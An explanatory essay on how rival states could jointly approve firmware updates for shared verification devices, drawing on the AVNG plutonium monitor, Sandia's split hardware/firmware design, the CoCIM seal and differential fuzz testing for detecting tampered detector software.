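# Joint Approval of Firmware Updates for Shared Verification Devices

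## Why a change of code is a problem between rivals

Joint approval of firmware updates requires parties who distrust one another to agree before anyone changes the software inside a device they all rely on. The idea belongs mainly to arms control, where states that accept limits on their weapons need instruments to check that the other side complies. Under New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian deployed nuclear warheads at 1,550 each, inspectors used neutron counters at the other country's sites. Researchers now propose monitoring devices for data centres that run artificial intelligence (AI). Such a device usually contains a small computer, and new software can change what the device measures, reports or leaks.

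Suppose state B, the *host*, has agreed with state A, the *inspector*, to keep no more than a fixed number of warheads in a certain storage building. A small monitor at the only door measures the radiation from each container that passes, determines whether the container holds a warhead, and keeps a count. A relies on that count and has no other view of the building. B does not want A to learn how its warheads are built, which the raw radiation measurements could reveal. If an engineer then finds a mistake in the monitor's software, someone has to write a correction and someone has to install it.

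### How new code reaches a device

*How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes firmware as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. In the monitor, the firmware reads the detector, applies the test for a warhead and updates the count.

Programmers write firmware as source code, which other programmers can read. In a *build*, a program called a compiler translates the source code into a *binary*, the machine instructions that the processor runs. Reviewers of the source code therefore don't read the instructions that the device runs. Jay Brotz, in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, points out that the binary also varies with the compiler and its settings.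 Two honest builds of the same source code can differ.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, has published a general scheme for the remaining steps. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021) sets out the sequence, and *RFC 9124* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) lists what each update must include. A simplified version of the sequence follows.

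1. The author computes a *hash* of the binary, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes.
2. The author writes a manifest, a small file that contains the hash, the kind of device the update fits, and a sequence number higher than that of any earlier version.
3. The author signs the manifest. A digital *signature* depends on a pair of keys: only the signer holds the private key that produces it, while every device stores the public key that checks it.
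4. The device checks the signature and the sequence number. A number lower than the one already on board means rejection. This is *rollback protection*, and it stops an attacker from sending an old, properly signed version in order to exploit a flaw that the newer version had fixed.
5. The device fetches the binary, computes its hash and compares the result with the hash in the manifest.
6. The device restarts. A small program, the bootloader, runs before anything else and checks the stored binary again before starting it. This *start-up check* catches a file that someone swapped after the download.

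These checks establish that a binary came from the holder of the private key and was not altered on the way, but not what the code does. Moran and colleagues note that a firmware update is "by definition, remote code execution", and that few defences remain if an attacker has taken over the trusted signer. Rivals also have to plan for a dishonest signer, who is just as dangerous.

Moran et al. assume that engineers will keep at least a minimal part of the bootloader unchanged for the life of the device, because a failed update there could leave the device unable to start. The bootloader and the public keys it checks against therefore determine who controls every later version, so A and B have to agree on both before the monitor is mounted on the wall.

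### Two kinds of trust in one box

Brotz defines *authentication* as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete measurements. *Host certification* is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe in its facility and will not reveal secrets outside the agreement. Brotz reduces both to one test, which is whether the device does what the parties agreed and nothing else.

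The two processes interfere with each other. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) of Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, observed in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that host and inspector will each insist on being the last to examine the equipment in private. The last to do so could also tamper with it. Brotz therefore treats a device as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it in a shop.

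Random selection partly solves this problem for hardware. The host examines several identical copies, then the inspector picks one at random for use and takes another home to dismantle. The host has checked every copy but could not know which one the inspector would dismantle. MacArthur and colleagues call this method powerful but concede that nobody understands its practicalities well.

Software is harder to check, because a few lines of code are enough for a fraud and the device looks the same. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, built a gamma-ray detector and attacked it as a host might. In one scenario, the two sides agree to measure warheads on a Friday between two and three in the afternoon. The researchers hid a script that replaced functions in a common software library. During that hour, the script duplicated a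 random tenth of the recorded gamma rays, so that a warhead with a tenth of its fissile material removed would look whole. It did not alter the measurement program, so a hash of the program's source code would still have matched.

As a countermeasure, they ran the detector through a random series of settings, kept secret from the host, before handing it over, and repeated the series when it came back. A statistical comparison of the outputs exposed both kinds of tampering they tried. But the first outputs are a baseline for only one version of the system. An honest update may change the outputs too, so the inspector would need a new baseline, taken from a copy that it already trusts.

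Both states must check any change to the monitor's code, because neither can rely on the other's check and approval of the old version is little evidence about the new one. If A's engineers write the correction for the monitor at the door, B must find out whether the new version also sends out warhead measurements, perhaps in the timing of a blinking status light. If B's engineers write it, A must find out whether the monitor will skip containers that arrive on a certain night.

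In *Introduction to Methods Demonstrations for Authentication*, a paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Kouzes, Hansen and Pitts (2002) describe how an inspector can compare installed software with a trusted "gold" copy, by hash or byte for byte. This check does not work for a new version, which has no gold copy yet. To make one, somebody has to go through the custom code, preferably line by line, looking for hidden switches, among other things. Kouzes and colleagues also hold that authentication must follow any repair. Getting documentation from suppliers can be slow. They asked eight vendors for detailed documentation, two were willing to start on a confidentiality agreement, and after four months one agreement was in place.

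New START limited the problem by using simple instruments. According to Vavrek and colleagues, an inspector who supplied the equipment had to send it 30 days ahead, and the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present. Inspectors authenticated the equipment mostly by holding calibration sources to the neutron detectors, and did little or no testing of the counter's software. Vavrek and colleagues expect that a treaty under which inspectors measure warheads directly would need much stricter procedures.

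### When the manufacturer belongs to one side

Ordinary products avoid these problems by putting one party in charge of updates. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of monitoring hardware for AI chips, explains that a consumer device accepts new firmware if the manufacturer has signed it. The buyer trusts the manufacturer, or at least has no reason to see it as an adversary. But if a company in A makes the monitor, this arrangement gives A, or anyone in A who can pressure the company, the power to rewrite the firmware of a device inside B's building. If the company is in B, then B can rewrite the firmware of the device that is supposed to check B.

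A milder version of this problem came up in Norway in 2025. The Oslo transport operator Ruter tested the security of two electric buses at an isolated mountain site, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and one from the Dutch maker VDL. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Yutong, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, had direct digital access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory exploit this access to affect the bus. Fortune (2025) reported that Yutong could have turned the buses off remotely, and that Ruter would tighten its security requirements.

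Yutong disputed this in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, saying that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval and that they cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, not vehicle control. Ruter had reported a capability, not an incident, so the two accounts differ over what the maker could do. Operator approval would not settle the matter, because an operator who cannot examine a binary has to rely on the maker's description of it.

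Still, requiring both states' consent is better than requiring only one's, and the technology for it is ordinary. Moran et al. describe critical infrastructure in which a device accepts firmware only if both the author and the operator have signed it. A and B could do the same with their monitor by storing two public keys in it, one for each state.

### A bad update gets in, or a good one stays out

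With two keys in the monitor, neither state can install new code alone, but either can now block the other's. The dangers are that a harmful update gets in, or that a needed one never arrives, leaving the monitor running with a known flaw.

A rule against changing code can block security patches without any malice. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, tightened its rules for equipment on its list of security risks and barred even minor changes to devices it had already authorized. It added foreign-made drones to the list that December and foreign-made routers in March 2026, so the new rules also barred the patches that keep those devices safe. The FCC waived the ban for routers on the day it listed them, and for drones a month after listing. In May 2026 its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026)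 extended both waivers to at least January 2029 and widened the range of updates they cover. The FCC could correct its own rule alone, whereas two rival states would first have to agree that the rule needed correcting.

A and B may not both want to fix a flaw in the monitor. B gains from every week of delay if the flaw lets it move containers past the monitor uncounted, while A gains if the flaw leaks B's warhead measurements. A proper review takes a long time, so a state that is stalling can look just like one that is being careful.

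Under *k-of-n approval*, a device accepts an update only if at least k of n named signers have validly signed it. A 2-of-3 rule, for example, requires signatures from any two of the three signers.

To force a bad update through, someone must corrupt or deceive k of the n signers, while blocking a good one takes n − k + 1 refusals. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising k makes bad updates harder to force through but good ones easier to block. When A and B are the only signers, either state can install what it likes if one signature is enough, and either can block every update if the monitor needs both. Adding signers can make both harder. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three signers to push an update through and three to stop one. That helps only if the additional signers are independent of A and B and have some means of knowing what they sign.

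Signature rules of this kind appear in proposals for AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes giving major states a veto over new rules, but warns that a single approver could then hold the system hostage.

### Four questions and partial evidence

For the monitor at B's door, or for any shared device, an approval procedure has to answer four questions:

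- Who reads the code?
- What ties the binary in the device to the code that those people read?
- Who authorizes the update?
- How fast can an urgent fix pass?

Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. Five states can sign a binary that none of them has examined, and a flawless review can take a year, during which the devices still have the vulnerability that the update was meant to fix.

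No rival states are known to operate a full system of joint approval. Vavrek and colleagues wrote in 2024 that authentication, which means establishing that a device can be trusted, "remains an open problem in arms control". That problem exists even before anyone updates the device. Some engineers prefer designs that avoid it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the traffic of AI data centres without any processor that both sides must trust. The inspector receives only hashes of the traffic, and passive optical splitters let the host see every bit sent to the inspector. One reason the paper gives for this approach is that no single known technique gives enough assurance, against a highly capable adversary, that a chip is free of sabotage, and that nobody can patch sabotage built into a chip after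 it has shipped. The device is so far only a design.

The evidence therefore has to come from cases that solved part of the problem, several of them outside arms control. The most direct way to settle who reads the code is to have both sides write it. MacArthur and colleagues cite one partial demonstration, the AVNG plutonium monitor, which American and Russian laboratories developed together.

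## The AVNG plutonium monitor: one design written by both sides

The AVNG measures the plutonium in a sealed container and shows only whether the contents meet three agreed conditions. It grew out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) proposed in 1996 so that the agency could inspect plutonium released from the two states' weapons programmes. *AVNG System Objectives and Concept* (Razinkov, Kondratov et al., 2010) dates the contract for the machine to 30 November 2001. The work took place at VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, in partnership with two American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. Russia acted as host and the United States as inspector.

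### Red and green lamps

The three conditions are that the container holds plutonium, that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and that the plutonium weighs more than two kilograms. A low ratio indicates weapons-grade material. A gamma-ray detector tests the first two conditions, and a neutron counter's reading, combined with the ratio, gives the mass. A computer compares each result with its threshold and passes on only a yes or a no. Engineers call these answers *attributes*, and the operator's panel has a green and a red lamp for each.

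The detailed measurements stay behind an *information barrier*. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes the barrier as a series of simple protections in hardware, software and procedure, layered so that no single failure can release a secret. In the AVNG, a shielded room blocked radio signals. The machine had no permanent memory for measurement data, and it cleared its working memory at the end of each mode and after any unexpected event.

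MacArthur, Langner and colleagues (2010) concede in *The Attribute Measurement Technique* that a panel of lamps can't do much to persuade an inspector. A machine whose lamps were always green would look the same as a working one measuring a genuine item. The AVNG therefore has two modes. In the secure mode, the inspector sees only the lamps. In the open mode, an external monitor also displays the gamma-ray spectrum, the neutron results and the calculated values, so that the inspector can follow the measurement of a known, unclassified sample. The machine allows the open mode only when its optical sensors detect the two grooves around containers for unclassified samples.

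The inspector can use open measurements to judge secret ones only if the machine does the same thing in both modes. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the design enforced this. A measurement computer takes the data and decides each attribute, and a separate control computer reads the groove sensors and runs the panel. Information flows only from the measurement computer to the control computer, so the measurement program has no signal that would let it behave differently in the open mode.

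However, the control computer receives that signal, and it also drives the lamps. Dishonest code on it could be written to turn red answers green only in the secure mode. At the machine's demonstration in June 2009, the operators took a one-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.25, filled in the groove on its container so that the machine would treat it as secret, and measured it in the secure mode. The correct result was a pass on the first condition and a fail on the other two. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues (2010) report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the correct lamps. A single run of this kind would still miss code set to activate on a particular date.

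### What each side wrote and built

Both sides wrote the specification, but most of the code was Russian. Experts from the two states and the IAEA took part in the initial design, and American specialists reviewed the plans, the choice of parts and the test results at joint meetings over several years. According to *AVNG* (2019), an annotated bibliography by Smith and MacArthur, the United States funded the work and VNIIEF built and demonstrated the machine.

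*Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) reports that VNIIEF adapted two American programs, one from Livermore to analyse the gamma rays and one from Los Alamos to analyse the neutrons. Los Alamos was also due to export the measuring equipment. MacArthur and colleagues cited the AVNG as a partial demonstration, but said it explored some of the issues of joint development "rather than being a true joint development".

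*AVNG System Software* (Modenov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) sets out two requirements for the programs. A hardware failure must not release data on the isotopes or the mass, and experts must be able to examine the source code of both the programs and the operating system. The team chose eCos, a small operating system with public source code. By July 2005 the control computer's program was complete and being debugged. Debugging was slow because the engineers simulated as many faults and outside disturbances as they could. Parts of the measurement computer's program were still unfinished.

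Four years later VNIIEF ran the AVNG for an American delegation over three days. The machine stood in a secure area, while the Americans sat in a conference room with a telephone line to the operators and watched each morning's video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to wave at the camera, and each day they handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag. They also chose which plutonium sample the machine measured next. The machine shut down properly when the operators opened a door during a secure measurement or cut the power.

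The demonstration completed the contract. Thron and colleagues list the measures that raised the observers' confidence, including shared design and documentation, seals, random choice of samples and the video. The list does not include comparing the installed software with a trusted copy.

### Changes made by telephone and e-mail

VNIIEF first built the AVNG's control electronics from individual components, with more than a hundred signal lines running to the two computers. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues report in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* that this version proved unreliable in debugging and that the team replaced it with off-the-shelf modules, which come with their own standard software. The change presumably meant rewriting the code that read the sensors.

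The closest thing to a record of how the partners handled changes is a Livermore paper, *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010). Luke recalls two face-to-face meetings a year in the early stages, monthly conference calls and free contact by e-mail, and credits them with letting the experts make "changes and additions in the design" in good time. The partners were colleagues on a shared project and relied on these conversations. Luke describes no rule about who had to agree to a change and no check of one version against the next.

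That was reasonable for a prototype, because no treaty depended on the AVNG's results and the demonstration used unclassified plutonium reference material with certified properties. Under a working treaty, each change could help one side cheat, and a correction might be needed when the two governments were hardly speaking. Luke calls free communication between technical experts an absolute requirement for cooperative design. An agreement that provided for updates would have to protect that communication even when relations were poor.

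Luke's other lessons are that the project took much too long, partly because of budgets and policy decisions outside the engineers' control, and that staff turnover delayed it further. The demonstration came seven and a half years after the contract. By then, people who knew why the code was written as it was had left, and many more would leave if a device stayed in service for twenty years.

### "Could it work?" and "Is it working?"

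The AVNG was MacArthur's main example when he compared joint development with the usual way of building such instruments. Usually, one party designs and builds a machine and satisfies itself that it is sound, and the other party then has to check the finished product. MacArthur and colleagues cite IAEA inspections, where the inspector normally supplies the equipment, and an American demonstration system, which the host designed and then let the inspectors examine under tight limits.

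In *Joint Development* (2011), MacArthur describes an alternative in which the parties design the machine together, cooperate on building and testing it, and each receive a system made to the agreed design. He expects a better design, because each side's checkers can ask for what they need from the start. The inspector also learns what the machine can do, solving faults together builds confidence, and third countries can accept an open design more easily. He expects joint work to be expensive and slow, with heavy paperwork and "lots and lots of travel", but notes that most of these problems also occur in projects shared between organisations in one country. Joint manufacture is harder than joint design, so he suggests substitutes, such as having one side watch the other build, or choosing parts at random from a common stock.

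MacArthur's main reservation is that joint work helps to establish whether a machine built to this design would give true answers ("Could it work?") but does not directly establish whether the particular machine in the host's building gives true answers today ("Is it working?"). He warns that a successful joint project might create a false sense of security about the second question.

A software update raises both questions again. The update changes the design, so somebody has to assess whether the new version could work, and every device that receives it then needs a fresh check. Joint designers can answer the first question if their team still exists and has a budget.

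### Two identical copies

On the second question, MacArthur suggests that each side could keep a copy of the same machine. The host would complete host certification of its copy, and the inspector would authenticate its own in private, taking as long as it likes. In 2011 he left open whether showing that the copies remain equal would in effect authenticate the host's machine. A year earlier, he and his colleagues had written only that such a demonstration "adds to monitor confidence".

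The suggestion has two weaknesses even before anyone changes the code. If the inspector's copy and the host's copy contain the same hidden trick, they will still match. Proving that the copies match is also hard. A hash can show that two files are the same, but somebody must read the file from the host's machine by a route that the host can't falsify, and a hash can't reveal altered detectors or circuits.

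In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) tested the comparison on three real gamma-ray detectors from two makers. They ran each detector through the same 100 random combinations of settings, once with untampered software and once with software that secretly duplicated about half of the recorded gamma rays on Sundays. They then compared the spectra from one detector with those from another, which stood in for the inspector's trusted copy.

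Honest detectors differed considerably from one another. An honest detector compared with itself scored about 0.6 on the measure of disagreement, while pairs of different honest detectors typically scored between 3 and 15, depending on the settings. The Sunday measurements stood out by eye above this uneven baseline only when the scores were plotted against one setting, the pulse width. The method's ability to detect a smaller fraud has not yet been measured. If a host removed a tenth of the material, as in the earlier experiment by Vavrek and colleagues, the resulting score might fall within the normal variation between two honest detectors.

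The copy does help with updates, because it can supply the new baseline that each version needs. A detector already in the host's hands can't, since the host may have tampered with it. Suppose the two states want to move from version 1 to version 2. The inspector loads version 2 on its own copy, studies it without being exposed to the host's secrets, and records its outputs as the new baseline. The host tests version 2 on a separate copy. When both are satisfied, they load version 2 on the device in service, and the inspector checks that device against the new baseline.

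Until the last step, the copies differ, so comparing them is useless. If the host installs a rushed fix alone, the inspector will find a difference and can't easily tell an honest repair from an attack. If the inspector refuses version 2, the copies will differ until the dispute is settled. Comparison also can't reveal a trick in version 2 itself, because both machines would contain it, so the procedure depends entirely on the inspector finding it by examining the code.

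### Five ways to examine software

In *Strengthening Software Authentication with the ROSE Software Suite* (2006), Greg White of Lawrence Livermore, one of the American specialists on the AVNG, described how such an examination would work. The inspector needs both the application's source code and its binary. The compiler that produced the binary also needs checking, since a doctored compiler can insert code that appears in no source file. The operating system and the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer, need checking too, as do the compilers used to build them, which are often different. An update to any of these items raises the same doubts about that item, and a new compiler can change the binary even if the application's source code stays the same.

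White lists five methods of authentication, each with gaps that the others may cover:

1. Testing with many varied inputs shows whether the program behaves correctly on those inputs. It can't be complete, because a fault may depend on a sequence. The Therac-25, a Canadian radiation therapy machine, gave huge overdoses between 1985 and 1987 when an operator entered a dose, cleared it and entered another.
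2. Reading the source code requires an expert in both the programming language and the physics. Convoluted code or misleading comments can defeat even an expert, and so can comments and names in a foreign language, a likely difficulty for Americans reading code from Sarov.
3. Coverage tools report which parts of the program never ran during the tests. A reader still has to work out what those parts are for, and the tools are no help with dishonest code that did run.
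4. Automated analysis of the source code can trace connections across many files that a reader would miss. It can't show what the compiler did afterwards. In one version of Internet Explorer, the programmers had included a step to erase a password from memory, and the compiler removed the step as unnecessary.
5. Automated analysis of the binary examines what the machine really runs. The binary has lost most of the structure and labels of the source, however, so its meaning is hard to recover.

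The last two work best together. In *Using Rose and Compass for Authentication* (2009), White reports that colleagues wrote checks for the same bad programming practices in source code and in binaries. Most turned up in both, but some turned up only in the source code and others only in the binary.

### A trigger that waits for Friday

White describes a fraud that input testing can't find, in which a program follows the rule "Every Friday, pass the third container measured." That container would pass whatever it held. A tester could measure thousands of genuine and fake items from Monday to Thursday and get a correct result every time. White concludes that only tracing how the clock's value affects the program's decisions will reveal such a rule.

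Li and colleagues have since shown a partial workaround that treats the clock as another input. Before each measurement, they set the system time to a random moment in the previous seven days. A trigger that is active one day in seven has a 6/7 chance of being missed by a single measurement, so its chance of being missed by all 100 is (6/7)^100, or about one in five million.

The chance of catching a trigger depends on how well the tester guesses what kind it is. If the code cheated for only one hour in a year, and the tester drew 100 times from the whole year, the chance of hitting that hour would be about 1 per cent. White's rule also applies only to the third container, and a tester who moves the clock before every measurement might never measure three containers on the same simulated Friday. Testing the clock therefore makes a crude trigger harder to hide, but someone still has to trace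 the code to find a careful one.

### Look, but don't touch

White rules out letting the inspector run a tool over the source code that adds its own checks, such as a line that stops the program if it writes outside its allotted memory. The host would then have to trust code that the inspector had altered, and the host's own certification would no longer apply. White cites an accepted principle that protecting the host's secrets comes first. In *Tools for Authentication* (2008), White leaves open the possibility that the inspector could run an altered copy in its own laboratory to learn how the unaltered program behaves.

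The same restriction applies to repairs. An inspector who finds a flaw in the deployed code can report it and test a correction at home, but can't install anything. The correction has to go through the host, who may not want the flaw fixed.

White also sets conditions for the examination. The developer should not know exactly which tests the inspector will run, since they could then write code to pass them. The inspector should have no tight or fixed deadline and must spend some of the time away from the developer. Above all, the parties should preserve "a continuing ability to re-test the software into the future", in case new concerns or better tools appear. On this view, approval is always provisional. Effective re-testing will sometimes reveal a flaw in a version that both sides have already accepted, and they will then need another update.

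### Code small enough to leave alone

The best way to reduce all this work is to have less code. In *Increasing Inspectability of Hardware and Software for Arms Control and Nonproliferation Regimes* (2001), White described an ideal system that is only as complex as its task requires, with the source of every program, circuit and development tool open to both countries. White thought it probably unattainable but worth approaching. One step was to replace full computers with microcontrollers, which are small single-purpose computers. Another was to use eCos, the operating system that the AVNG later used. It has more than 200 settings that let developers remove the parts they don't need, until it occupies four kilobytes of memory. White later compared the old operating system MS-DOS, which fits on one 1.44-megabyte floppy disk, with Windows Vista, which required 15 gigabytes, roughly ten thousand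 times as much.

The choice of programming language matters for similar reasons. White prefers C to C++, in which a line of code may call different functions depending on definitions elsewhere in the program. White describes a working attack on C++ that needed five files and fewer than sixty lines, and that existing compilers did not catch. One of White's rules for C is to build all libraries into the binary in advance and never load them while the program runs. That rule would have blocked the method Vavrek and colleagues used to replace library functions at run time, although a host could still try to alter the binary itself. Vavrek and colleagues note that recent advice still favours C over C++.

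White argues for simplicity because it makes checking easier, but it should also reduce the number of updates. If a device's makers have removed the operating system's networking code, a flaw found in that code requires no update, and the two states have nothing to negotiate. The remaining parts still need maintenance. Red Hat supported eCos when the AVNG team selected it, and another group had taken over by 2005. The licence also required developers to share any change to eCos on a public mailing list, so two states that fixed the operating system together could not have kept the fix private.

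The AVNG followed this advice only in part. It ran eCos and had simple, well-documented modules, but it used two industrial personal computers. It also relied more on software to control the flow of secrets than earlier American systems had, and Luke remarks that the Russian side was more comfortable with software solutions. When code is part of the information barrier, changing it can expose the host's secrets, so the host has more to re-examine with each change.

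Some updates change what the device checks for instead of fixing a mistake. One advantage MacArthur saw in modular design was that the parties could easily change the attributes later. Moving the AVNG's mass threshold from two kilograms to three might mean editing one number in the source code. Both states would then have a new binary, and each would need to satisfy itself that nothing else had changed.

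## Sandia's split design: the host's hardware, the inspector's firmware

In the AVNG, the host wrote most of the code that the inspector would have had to trust. Researchers at Sandia have since published a design in which the host builds the electronics that handle its secrets, but the inspector writes the firmware that runs on them. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) present the design in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* as a way to raise the inspector's confidence while protecting the host's information.

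### One barrier for many measurements

The design derives from two instruments that Sandia built around 2000. TRIS compared an object's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template, and TRADS estimated a minimum mass of plutonium. Both used the same processing unit, in which a physical barrier separated the analysis of secret data (the *red side*) from the messages to and from the user (the *black side*). In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) write that sharing the unit saved design costs and authentication work. They are more critical of using a commercial processor both to run an instrument and to analyse its data, because every party must then be sure that the processor does nothing else.

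Polack and colleagues proposed dividing the instrument into simple modules, with data passing in one direction only, so that a processor at the end of the chain could not change how the detector behaved. The module before the processor would sort the gamma rays into a limited number of energy ranges, so the processor would never receive the full spectrum. TRIS condensed 1,024 ranges to 16 for its comparison. They also suggested that the two parties could supply alternate modules, so that each would control what goes into and comes out of the other's.

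No treaty has yet allowed measurements that confirm an object is a warhead, and negotiators may choose a measurement too late for engineers to build an instrument from scratch. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*, therefore planned a single piece of barrier hardware for many kinds of sensor. Its main chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuit arrangement is set by a file loaded onto it. An FPGA has fewer unneeded functions that a cheat could exploit than a microprocessor does. The two sides could examine the hardware once and load different firmware for each sensor, reusing parts such as the code that processes the detector's pulses.

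Reprogrammable hardware makes updates routine but tampering easier, because a chip that accepts a new circuit from the inspector will also accept one from the host unless something on the board prevents it.

### Who supplies what

A measurement with the 2024 design would go as follows.

1. The host supplies the red-side hardware.
2. The inspector supplies the firmware for it.
3. The detector's signals enter the red side, where the firmware analyses them and reduces them to a result that is not secret, such as a yes or a no.
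4. The red side passes the result to two black sides, one supplied by each party, and each party reads it from its own.

The split gives each part to the side with less reason to corrupt it. A host trying to pass off a fake warhead would want to hide a rule in the code, such as White's rule about the third container on a Friday, but the inspector writes the code. An inspector seeking the host's secrets would want to hide a transmitter or a spare memory chip in the electronics, but the host builds them. The inspector therefore no longer has to search the host's code for hidden switches, nor does the host have to dismantle the inspector's circuit boards on the red side.

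The inspector still has to find out whether the host's board runs the firmware faithfully. The board could alter the detector's signals before the firmware receives them, load a different file, or change a "no" result to "yes" before sending it. The inspector's black side accurately displays whatever message arrives, but that message may be false. Signing the result in firmware would help only if the host could not extract the signing key from hardware it built.

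The host still has to read the inspector's code. The firmware could run a different test from the agreed one, such as whether the plutonium weighs more than four kilograms instead of two, or it could report a genuine warhead as a fake. The host's hardware can limit how much information leaks. If the board releases one yes or no per measurement, always at the same moment, the firmware can leak at most one bit each time.

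### Where each side can look

In 2019, Brotz mentioned that the host and inspector might each supply some components and assemble the device together. Brotz also described the stages of development at which either side can inspect the device. Development starts with written requirements that both parties accept and that forbid any unlisted function. Engineers then develop the hardware and firmware separately before combining them. At every stage, the checkers compare the new product with the last one they trusted.

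For an FPGA, developers turn the requirements into source code that describes circuits. Software turns the source code into a netlist, which is a list of circuit elements and their connections, and then into a bitfile, the binary that the chip loads. Checking this chain means comparing the source code with the requirements, the netlist with the source code, and the bitfile with the netlist. These *functional comparisons*, as Brotz calls them, test whether each product does everything the earlier one specified and nothing more. The results leave some doubt, and in many cases the tools are still being researched or do not exist.

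Once a bitfile has passed, it can serve as the reference for an *exact comparison*, in which a single different bit means failure. An update has no such reference yet, so it needs new functional comparisons, starting at the first stage it changes. If the inspector corrects a programming mistake, for example, the requirements and the circuit board remain approved.

Brotz proposes to judge each method by how often it recognises an honest match and how often it notices a changed design, with one organisation preparing the test cases and another working blind. Both rates affect how quickly an update can pass. If each of the three comparisons recognised an honest match 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would pass an honest update 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, of the time, so roughly one honest update in seven would lead to a dispute.

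### Changing the code in a split device

If the monitor at B's door used this design, the division of supply would also largely decide who does what in an update:

| Part that changes | Who writes the change | What the other side must review |
|---|---|---|
| Red-side firmware | Inspector | Leaks, false accusations, safety |
| Red-side hardware | Host | Whether the board still runs the firmware faithfully |
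| Inspector's black side | Inspector | Safety in the building, signals sent back to the red side |
| Host's black side | Host | Signals sent back to the red side |

To correct the red-side firmware, A's engineers would write and build the new version, then give B the source code and the bitfile. B would examine both and test the new version on a spare copy of its own board. Both parties would want to be present at the loading to check the file. B could confirm that it is the one B reviewed by comparing hashes. A would find it harder to confirm that the board received A's file, because any report of what the chip has loaded comes through B's hardware.

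Polack and colleagues considered loading programs from an external memory device at run time, so that the processor module would store little between measurements. The parties would then update the firmware by swapping memory cards with both sides present. But rollback protection requires a record of the last version run, and a module that stores nothing can't keep one. The designers would have to let the module store a version number, or the parties would have to check the card before every session.

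The black sides are easier to change because they handle no secrets. They probably contain the display and communications software, where urgent flaws are likely to appear. If the link from the red side carries data only outwards, each party could repair its own unit with little more than a safety check by the other.

B can still block a change to the red-side firmware by prolonging its review. If a flaw leaks B's measurements, B has to ask A for a correction, although it can stop presenting warheads until it receives one. Unlike the inspector of an AVNG, A can repair the code it depends on, but only if B allows it.

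Hardware changes can also cause delays. A bitfile fits one model of chip, so if the manufacturer discontinues that model, B has to redesign the board and A has to rebuild the firmware. Both reviews then start again.

### A seal at Y-12

In June 2022, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States held the Data Authentication Demonstration at Y-12, a working nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. One of the three visiting countries supplied the inspectors' device, and the exercise examined how host certification affected the inspectors' ability to authenticate the device's data.

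The device was a wired version of the Chain of Custody Item Monitor, a fibre-optic electronic seal from Sandia. Brotz, Wade and Schwartz, in *Non-RF Chain of Custody Item Monitor (CoCIM) Development Report*, call it one of the most mature and well-studied seals of its kind. The usual design has a radio, which is unnecessary or undesirable for some treaty uses. According to Brotz's *CoCIM Data Authentication* (2019), the seal signs all its data at the source and numbers every message so that missing messages can be detected. Its enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering.

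Host certification conflicts with the last of these protections. If the host opens the seal to look for hidden functions, it destroys the key that the inspector relies on. If the host examines the seal before the key is installed, it has had sole custody of the seal, and under Brotz's rule the inspector must treat the seal as the host's own. The signatures would still show that the messages came from that seal, and the numbering would show that none was missing, but neither would show that the seal still ran the inspector's program.

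A firmware update raises the same difficulty. Either someone opens the seal and then installs a new key, or the seal accepts new code while closed and both sides have to trust that update method. The Y-12 exercise was also a favourable case, because the four countries work together closely and a seal does not measure warheads.

They have since turned to equipment that stays in place. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority (DSA, 2024) describes an exercise at Sandia in which about 40 people from the same countries simulated a facility for producing and dismantling warheads. Earlier exercises had concentrated on single inspections, and this one added continuous monitoring. An inspector can take a portable instrument home for repair between visits, but a monitor in permanent use must be updated on the host's territory.

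### Testing by random inputs

An inspector who gets a device back from the host, or visits one in service, needs a way to check whether its software has changed. One approach is differential fuzz testing, which gives two systems the same series of random inputs and compares their outputs. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes a project to test how binaries respond to a wide range of inputs. Brotz and another of the split design's authors are collaborators on the project. Vavrek and colleagues' experiments applied differential fuzz testing to a whole detector, including its libraries, settings and hardware.

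They ran 100 measurements of 30 seconds each, with random settings, before and after tampering. For each pair of spectra they calculated a score:

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ)

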